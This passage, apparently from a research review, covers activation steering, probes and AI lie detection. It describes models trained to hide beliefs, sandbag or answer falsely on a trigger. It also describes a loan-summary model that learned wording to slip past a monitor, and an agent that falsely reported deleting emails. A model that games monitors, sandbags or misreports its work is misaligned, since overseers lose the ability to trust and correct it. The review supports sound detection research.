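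Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental setup is partly responsible for the poor SAE results. The feature descriptions on Neuronpedia are often wrong or limited to particular words, so a method could fail because its feature never represented the stated concept.

### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) start from that possibility in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that appeared to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

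On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench. Random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored as poorly as before, so the improvement didn't come from a more lenient judge. Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features for influence on the output. It seems that a feature that merely correlates with posts about baseball will often make the model write about baseball.

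SAE directions can therefore do better than their low AxBench scores, but this doesn't show that they match LoRA. AxBench fixes a concept first and then tests each method on it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that simple labels are easier targets, and the LoRA score is Wu and colleagues' published result for the old concepts. A fair comparison would require training LoRA on the new labels. The result also doesn't help anyone who needs a concept with no matching feature.

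Jørgensen and Hansen concede that prompting still has the higher overall score. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and see its value in research. If turning up a feature labeled "baseball" produces text about baseball, the label probably isn't just a quirk of one dataset.

### Vectors that imitate a prompt

One activation method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), has since scored higher than prompting on AxBench's own metric. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Their method learns a direction for each layer and a small function that sets the strength at each token, training both to reproduce the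 effect of the prompt.

The method scored 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller Gemma, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting. The improvement came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

Exact formatting instructions were harder. The larger Gemma followed 71.9 percent of them with the best activation method and 85.7 percent with prompting, though the best activation method beat prompting on two of the four models tested. Using both together worked better than either alone. Adding a single-layer version of the method to prompting raised the larger Gemma from 85.7 to 93.1 percent with almost no loss of coherence. So steering may be more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement, and this kind of steering needs examples of successful prompting to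 learn from anyway.

### Counting the side effects

AxBench penalises a method for irrelevant or clumsy answers, but it does not test whether the model also became worse at mathematics or more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) added such checks and compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models.

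They measured the target effect by how clearly answers express the concept, again from 0 to 2. Eleven other metrics track side effects: fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, success of attacks on the model's safeguards, and refusal of harmless requests. The overall side effect is the average loss,

D = (1/11) Σⱼ (xⱼ without steering − xⱼ with steering) / sⱼ

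where xⱼ is the score on metric j and sⱼ is the length of its scale. The sign is reversed for metrics on which a lower score is better. A D of 0.12 means an average loss of 12 percent of the scale. The average can hide a disaster, since a method that ruined one ability completely and left the other ten intact would get only 0.09.

No activation steering method produced a stronger target effect than the main prompting baseline on either model without also causing larger side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, with a D of 0.11 and 0.12. Its effect was stronger than the prompt's, but so were its side effects. Whether they are acceptable depends on the use, and weighting the eleven metrics equally won't suit everyone. Methods that involve no training on the steered output, such as difference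 of means and SAE features, generally had worse trade-offs than methods that learn the intervention.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these improvements disappeared or turned into losses. The vectors evidently included other properties besides the intended concept, just as the sentiment vector in the two-dimensional example included review length.

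They also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English. The table shows results for the smaller model. The last column is the share of the improvement in the AxBench score that remains after the change of language.

| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Loss of relevance: English / other | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 100% |
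| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 46% |

Difference of means loses over half of its overall benefit in the other languages. It expresses the concept just as well there, but its answers lose more than twice as much relevance.

### Probes as a training signal

Methods that only read activations avoid this kind of damage, and their best result on a hard task so far involves long factual answers. Checking one such answer can take dozens of web searches, one for each claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to do most of the checking while training Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims.

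1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search.
3. Prasad and colleagues trained one probe on Gemma's activations to locate claims and another to predict which were false.
4. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and write the new wording.
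5. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. These scores, multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of legibility and relevance, became the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

A model trained against a probe may learn to fool it, so the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could still learn wording that misleads the probes, but it couldn't mislead them by changing its own activations.

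The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, 13 from resolving flagged claims, and 35 from inserting corrections into unfinished answers, which made the rest of each answer more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training. The full reduction also relies on generating 32 candidate revisions per flagged claim and using the probes to choose one.

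Prasad and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. Without the training, Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent using the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so the probes were already useful but training added a good deal. In another test, Gemma rated 256 candidate revisions from 1 to 10. Choosing by the probes' scores instead of these ratings gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. Gemma's activations thus held information about the quality of a revision that its ratings didn't reflect, much as LLaMA's activations held more information about sentiment than its answers did.

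The probes are also cheaper. Using them to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Nobody ran the Gemini version, so it's unclear how much less accurate the probes are.

Side effects were small. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve its result by saying less. Inserting corrections lowered the average to 59.1, and in rare cases repeated corrections made the text break down.

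The system caught only 56 percent of false claims, though about 85 percent of its flags were right. It properly corrected or retracted 58 percent of the false claims it caught, or about a third of all false claims. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, which the evaluation would count as successes. The baseline that came closest to the probes was a 12-billion-parameter model judging its own work, which is weaker than the dedicated language-model classifiers that companies use in production.

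## Do probes that read simple concepts also detect deception?

Goodfire's researchers could label the training data for their probes by having another model search the web. A search can show that a claim is false, but not whether the model that wrote it knew this at the time. For example, "I sent the attachment" is an honest mistake if the model believes the email went out, but a lie if the model has seen an error message. Sentiment labels don't depend on what the model knew.

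Probes trained on very simple data detect some kinds of lies, occasionally as well as other probes detect sentiment, but they miss other kinds almost completely. It is hard to tell how many of these misses are due to the probes, because many of the labels are also doubtful.

### What counts as a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and describe three ways a label can be wrong.

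A model's misleading behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of a belief about what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell a reflex from a bluff, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

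One of the harder cases Smith and colleagues discuss is a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. That could be a plan to conceal information or a habit of using harsher words for some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it is a habit because the training was so narrow, but nobody can tell from the summaries alone.

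Chat models rarely deceive in their usual role as an honest assistant, so researchers often have them role-play fictional scenarios that encourage deception. This creates a different problem, because a model that plays a dishonest salesman on request may not intend to mislead anyone.

Finally, a prompt may change the model's beliefs. Researchers often label a reply as a lie because it contradicts the model's answer in a neutral context, but both replies were honest if the new prompt changed the belief.

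Smith and colleagues also examine several workarounds. The most popular is to ignore intent and define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. This makes labelling easier, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. The definition also leaves out deception that involves no false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead in this way. For example, an agent that failed to delete any files could truthfully write "I went through every folder on your list", and a detector of false statements would not flag it.

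Another option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope they work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues point out that this has often worked in machine learning. But researchers still need trustworthy examples of the complex cases to find out whether it works here.

### The Apollo probe

The best-known attempt to go from simple to complex cases is a probe from Apollo Research, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one:

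1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Insert it in a transcript as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at "The blue whale is the" and doesn't reveal whether the statement is true.
4. Train a linear classifier on the activations to predict which instruction came before the reply.

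To judge a new reply of T tokens, the probe averages its scores over them:

s = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b)

The probe flags the reply if s is above a threshold. The researcher sets this threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of replies to ordinary instructions.

The replies are identical in both halves of the training data, so the probe can't rely on their wording. But the labels record which instruction the model received, and the model hasn't chosen to lie in any of the examples. The statements are also at least as simple as the phrases in SST-2.

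Even so, the probe transferred well from simple data to much more complicated material, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). However, it also gave false alarms on some completely honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The probe's detection rate is less certain than its AUROC because it depends on how the threshold is set. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of first averaging the scores within each reply, as the written method does. With the threshold corrected, the rate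 on a role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. A separate reproduction on the same kind of data, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), obtained a detection rate of 86.7 percent and an AUROC of 0.963, so the probe evidently ranks these replies well.

### Results by type of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues created Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark has seven datasets:

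- Instructed deception and the convincing game contain lies that the model tells because a prompt asks for them.
- Insider trading contains reports in which the model can conceal its misconduct.
- Harm-pressure choice has multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, which the model answers wrongly when the request sounds harmful.
- Harm-pressure knowledge report asks the model whether it knows the answer to such a question, and the model says no although it does.
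- Gender-Secret and Soft-Trigger use models fine-tuned to lie. One knows the user's gender and denies it, and the other answers falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect the lies in the knowledge-report dataset either.

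On that dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest replies higher scores than lies. A probe trained the same way at Llama's middle layer ranked the replies well but caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

High scores on this dataset also need to be interpreted with care, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without looking at any activations. A detector could do very well just by recognising "I do not know", much as word counts were enough to identify many harmful prompts.

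Some of the labels are also wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review Llama's harm-pressure choice data, and it disagreed with the reference answer for 34 percent of replies labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest. If the reference answer is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be correct, so a detector that does not flag it may sometimes be right. The reviewing model can also make mistakes.

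### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the Apollo method by changing its instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts accounted for only 2.5 percent.

They then wrote instruction pairs for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table shows the AUROC for some of these datasets. MASK is the honesty benchmark that Herbster and colleagues used to test steering.

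| Dataset | Default Apollo instructions | Best instructions for this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the instructions after seeing the results. The single probe that did best on a separate validation set averaged 0.721, only slightly better than the default. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can choose suitable instructions in advance, but this doesn't help with deception that nobody anticipated.

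Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contain enough information to separate the two classes almost perfectly, yet a probe trained on generic instructions can do worse than guessing. As with harmful prompts, a near-perfect score on familiar data is little evidence that a probe will work on other data.

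In *Rift* (2026), probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on one subject, such as geography, and then detected lies about two others. All six combinations of subjects gave an AUROC of 1.000. However, the lies all followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned to recognise it. Changing the subject isn't enough to rule this out, so a stricter test would also change how the model lies.

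### Prompted and trained lies

Prompted lies are convenient to study, but developers most want to catch models that learned to hide something during training. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. Some may have learned only to give a false answer to a particular question, like the model that responds to the name Alice.

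The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Two kinds have learned that the user is male or female and deny it. Another answers maths questions wrongly, but only in English. The rest invent citations about AI safety, promote themselves, overpraise the work of apparent Anthropic researchers, or evade requests that could increase animal suffering. Each model describes its behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then denies it in the answer.

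Cooney and colleagues kept only the replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. But they had also trained the models on such reasoning, so the reasoning could itself be a reflex. They checked this with new tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, the verb in a French translation of "I went to the bakery" has a different ending if the speaker is a woman. The gender models used the intended gender in 60 percent of these tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent on Qwen 3.6. We shouldn't expect a perfect score, because the models can answer some of the gender tasks properly without using the belief. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions.

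The study compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe.
- Did-You-Lie, a new probe. It asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the yes or no. Its training data includes lies that the model then admits and lies that it denies.
- Unrelated Questions, a method from 2023. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
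- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt.

The test of prompted lies used about 5,000 replies to trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It used 64 honest and 64 dishonest system prompts, with motives ranging from pressure to role-play. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

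The results were much worse on trained lies. The table compares these lies with prompted lies by the same base models. The figures are medians, except for the judge's result on prompted lies, which is a range across the two base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted / trained | AUROC: prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
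| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 / 0.82 | – |

An AUROC of 0.75 means the Apollo probe still separates lies from honest replies better than chance, but it is of little use at its strict threshold. If it flags 1 percent of honest replies on the new questions too, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only about 5 percent of the lies. The same calculation gives 31 percent for the Did-You-Lie probe.

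Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that part of the judge's advantage comes from how they built the test. They removed every reply whose reasoning showed no visible sign of the belief, so the judge always had a clue to find. As a result, the test includes no cases where a model lies without writing about it.

To test whether training caused the other detectors to fail, they also used prompts alone to make an ordinary Qwen model conceal the user's gender. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions performed at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so their failure doesn't depend on training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its decline on the trained version seems to be due to fine-tuning.

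The method is circular in a way that is hard to avoid. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie in some other way, so the test can include only lies that some other method can detect. The new model organisms also learned from examples written by a prompted model, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Lies that arose in another way could be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful in an audit alongside other methods.

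### Compliance, style and authorship

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for properties that probes may confuse with truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The resulting dataset has 8,916 replies, half of them from the ordinary assistant.

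Smith and colleagues would question whether a model that speaks as a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition of lying includes any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief, because the user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

In the original data, a probe could get every label right by noticing which system prompt came first. The researchers therefore inserted the assistant's true answers and the character's false ones after the same character prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed in this setting. Three further tests reversed the usual link between truth and another property:

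- Likelihood: worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- Character belief: the system prompt introduces a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer ignores the format, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

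All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. This helps explain some earlier failures, since ordinary training data contains few cases where the honest answer is disobedient or unlikely. A linear probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions passed all three tests and separated truth from falsehood best in the role-play data. Better training data can therefore fix some failures without a more complicated probe.

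Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about style. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when Kumar changed the text's style in eight ways. Training on varied styles brought the average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes hadn't seen. This worked for models with both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the larger models' apparent weakness came from narrow training data, not their size.

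Kumar also found that a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. The model's uncertainty about its next word didn't explain the results. Probes still transferred badly between domains, and reading a different layer didn't fix this. Varying the wording is evidently easier than supplying training data that covers every kind of lie.

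Detectors that read only text can learn shortcuts too. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested sandbagging detectors that convert a reply into a list of numbers and classify that list. They caught 89 percent of cases when the honest and deceptive replies came from a mixture of models, but only 2 percent when the same model wrote both. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could also tell two honest models apart. A method that checked whether a model's answers were consistent across contexts caught 67 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate, so sandbagging leaves some trace in the text.

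### Whole models as lie detectors

Linear probes are very simple classifiers, which might explain their failures. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) provides a useful comparison because it fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models with LoRA instead of using activation probes. Each model read a transcript that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" and had to answer A for yes or B for no.

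They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging, false statements of fact and misleading explanations of the model's own reasoning. To find lies, they asked each question neutrally and again under pressure, then looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about how each had arisen, and about 25 percent of the labels changed. One variant of sycophancy tested whether models judge a statement differently when it appears to be their own, and 46 percent of its labels were unstable.

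Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model. Training on a mixture of more types didn't help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. For example, a detector trained on false claims of being unable to make pictures from text characters also worked on a model that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

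Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The first two, which follow Smith and colleagues, are that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes and that some prompts may have changed the model's beliefs. The third is that a model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. If the computation that produces the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the explanation is wrong but conceals nothing. Training a model to report such a "lie" would then require it to give information it doesn't have.

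Prompting alone did much better on a larger model. Qwen3 235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it to. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. So the failure to generalise is specific to the fine-tuned detectors and doesn't show that lies are undetectable.

Methods that read the transcript also did better in Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to lie in a particular style. EleutherAI, an open research group that led for most of the month, published results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three model families.

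| Detector | Reads activations? | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Baseline probe, average over the reply | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Baseline probe, follow-up question | Yes | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Baseline Did-You-Lie probe | Yes | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI, text-based method | No | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, method with access to internals | Partly | 0.987 | 0.903 |

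Iris was already close to saturated, so the text-based method hardly improved on the baseline judge there, but it was far ahead of the baseline on Notus. The method used a judge with only 9 billion parameters, which first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims, and finally decided whether the reply was deceptive. The other EleutherAI method added the suspect model's own assessment of the transcript and, in some cases involving tools, a linear probe. Access to the model's internals therefore added fairly little.

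Each of the five linear probes EleutherAI tested gave reversed scores on at least one new dataset. But the contest also favored a judge that knows facts, because most of the lies were claims it could check. A judge weaker than the suspect model may be much less useful when the claim is about the suspect's goals or a result the judge can't verify. On the last day, another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI using a single pass through a fine-tuned model. Its AUROC was about 0.97 with access to internals and 0.95 without. Fine-tuning can evidently work well when the validation lies resemble those in training.

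### Choosing which directions to read

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove the parts of the activations that were specific to the training data, instead of training a separate probe for every kind of lie. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

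Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 main directions along which the training activations vary. For each direction, they gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to apply to other situations. They then trained a probe on only the 19 highest-rated directions, without any data from the new tasks.

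| Test | All activations | 19 selected directions | Best directions, found with test-task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The selection closed 78 percent of the gap to the best directions on insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. The directions with the most weight in the original probe mostly did not transfer. This use of interpretation to improve a detector is promising, but the evidence comes from one modestly sized model and one training dataset.

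Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid using labelled lies. They had models play honest and deceptive characters and took the difference of means between the two groups. The resulting persona direction transferred better at the middle layer than probes trained on a single dataset on three of the four Liars' Bench models, but it failed on Qwen. On lies about knowledge, it mostly responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was true.

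For those lies, they built a second direction from 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They added the same denial, "I do not know the answer", after every question and again took the difference of means. The denial is false only after the answerable questions. The two sets of questions still differ in subject and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time.

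The decisive test used real replies with identical wording. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest answers all read "I do not know the answer." The knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

A detector that adds the persona and knowledge directions ranked lies above honest answers better than a supervised probe at the same layer on all four models, though both were near chance on Qwen. But none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any model when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers. The combined detector would have finished 16th of 30 in the Aletheia's Quest contest.

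### False reports by agents

Testing agents avoids part of the label problem, because a record of their actions shows what they had already seen when they made a claim. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping, music and other applications. Each task includes some pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a tool that returns errors. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

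A language model compared each agent's report with the record. Excluding runs without a clear verdict, it labelled 24.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's. These labels describe misleading behaviour and distinguish a false report from a failure that the agent admits, but they don't establish an intention to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to detect the false reports. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations instead. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on real Gemini runs. That is impressive for long tasks with tools, but the probe can't be reading Gemini's own representation of what was true. It is more like a text monitor that uses another model's activations to detect when a report contradicts the record.

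Despite its high AUROC, the probe also missed most deceptive runs at a strict threshold. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9 percent). It caught 21 at a 2 percent false positive rate and all 37 at 5 percent. With so few cases, the true detection rate at the strictest threshold could be from about 9 to 34 percent.

These false positive rates are per turn, and a run in the benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1 percent rate would cause at least one false alarm in about 15 percent of honest 16-turn runs. At the 5 percent rate, where the probe catches every deceptive run, 56 percent of those honest runs would have at least one false alarm.

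## Do the methods work better or worse as models grow?

Most experiments so far have used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger. As models grow, a concept may become easier or harder for a probe to read, and, separately, a steering vector may gain or lose strength. It also matters whether a tool built in one model works in another, because researchers outside the leading companies can rarely examine the internals of the largest models.

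### Reading a concept

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception was much easier to detect with a probe in larger models. They tested six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two that DeepSeek had trained further to reason. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions on subjects such as nutrition and international law, and an argument for a wrong answer counted as deceptive. The probe used the activations at the last token.

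Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and between 70 and 80 percent for ordinary models with 7 billion or more. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model exceeded 90 percent, so both size and extra training can affect accuracy.

Part of the trend may come from differences in the texts. A separate model classified 66.5 percent of the smallest model's replies as deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent of the largest model's, because small models follow instructions to deceive less reliably. Boxo and colleagues filtered out unsuitable arguments, but each probe still classified a different set of texts. Giving every model the same arguments would remove this difference, but the probe would then detect whether the model recognises a false argument rather than whether it is deceiving anyone.

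Better probe results on this kind of text don't imply better detection elsewhere. A larger model is more likely to represent the answer it is defending as wrong, and it probably also has a clearer representation of the instruction to defend it. A probe can use either signal, but both may be absent when a model hides something it did earlier. Shortcuts such as tone may also become easier for a probe to read as models grow. The trend that Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models also covered only prompted lies.

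*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) makes a bolder claim about a related concept, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. It reports a power law across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and proposes using it to forecast the behaviour of larger ones. There are several reasons for caution:

- The score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2, which ranks the prompts backwards, counts as much as one with 0.8.
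- Each model's score comes from its best layer on the test data, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from.
- The trend leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't follow it, and the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters is an outlier.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025, *Aggregate and conquer*) found a smaller piece of evidence that size helps. They trained a nonlinear detector at every layer and combined the results. On a test of truthfulness, their detector beat GPT-4o's judgments when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but not to one with 8 billion.

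### Steering a concept

A concept that is easy for a probe to detect may still be hard to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B that were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

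Three comparisons of different sizes within a model family give conflicting results on how size affects steering: Billa's, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024), and *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026).

| | Ali and colleagues | Billa | Deshpande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
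| Models | Llama 2: 7, 13 and 70 billion | Pythia: 0.16 to 6.9 billion | OLMo 2: 7 and 32 billion |
| Concepts | Refusal | 23 pairs, such as Europe/Asia | Unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy |
| Output | Choice of A or B | One word | Up to 256 tokens of free text |
| Vector added at | One layer | One layer | Every layer |
| In larger models | Weaker effect | More concepts count as steerable | Usually worse results |

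Ali and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

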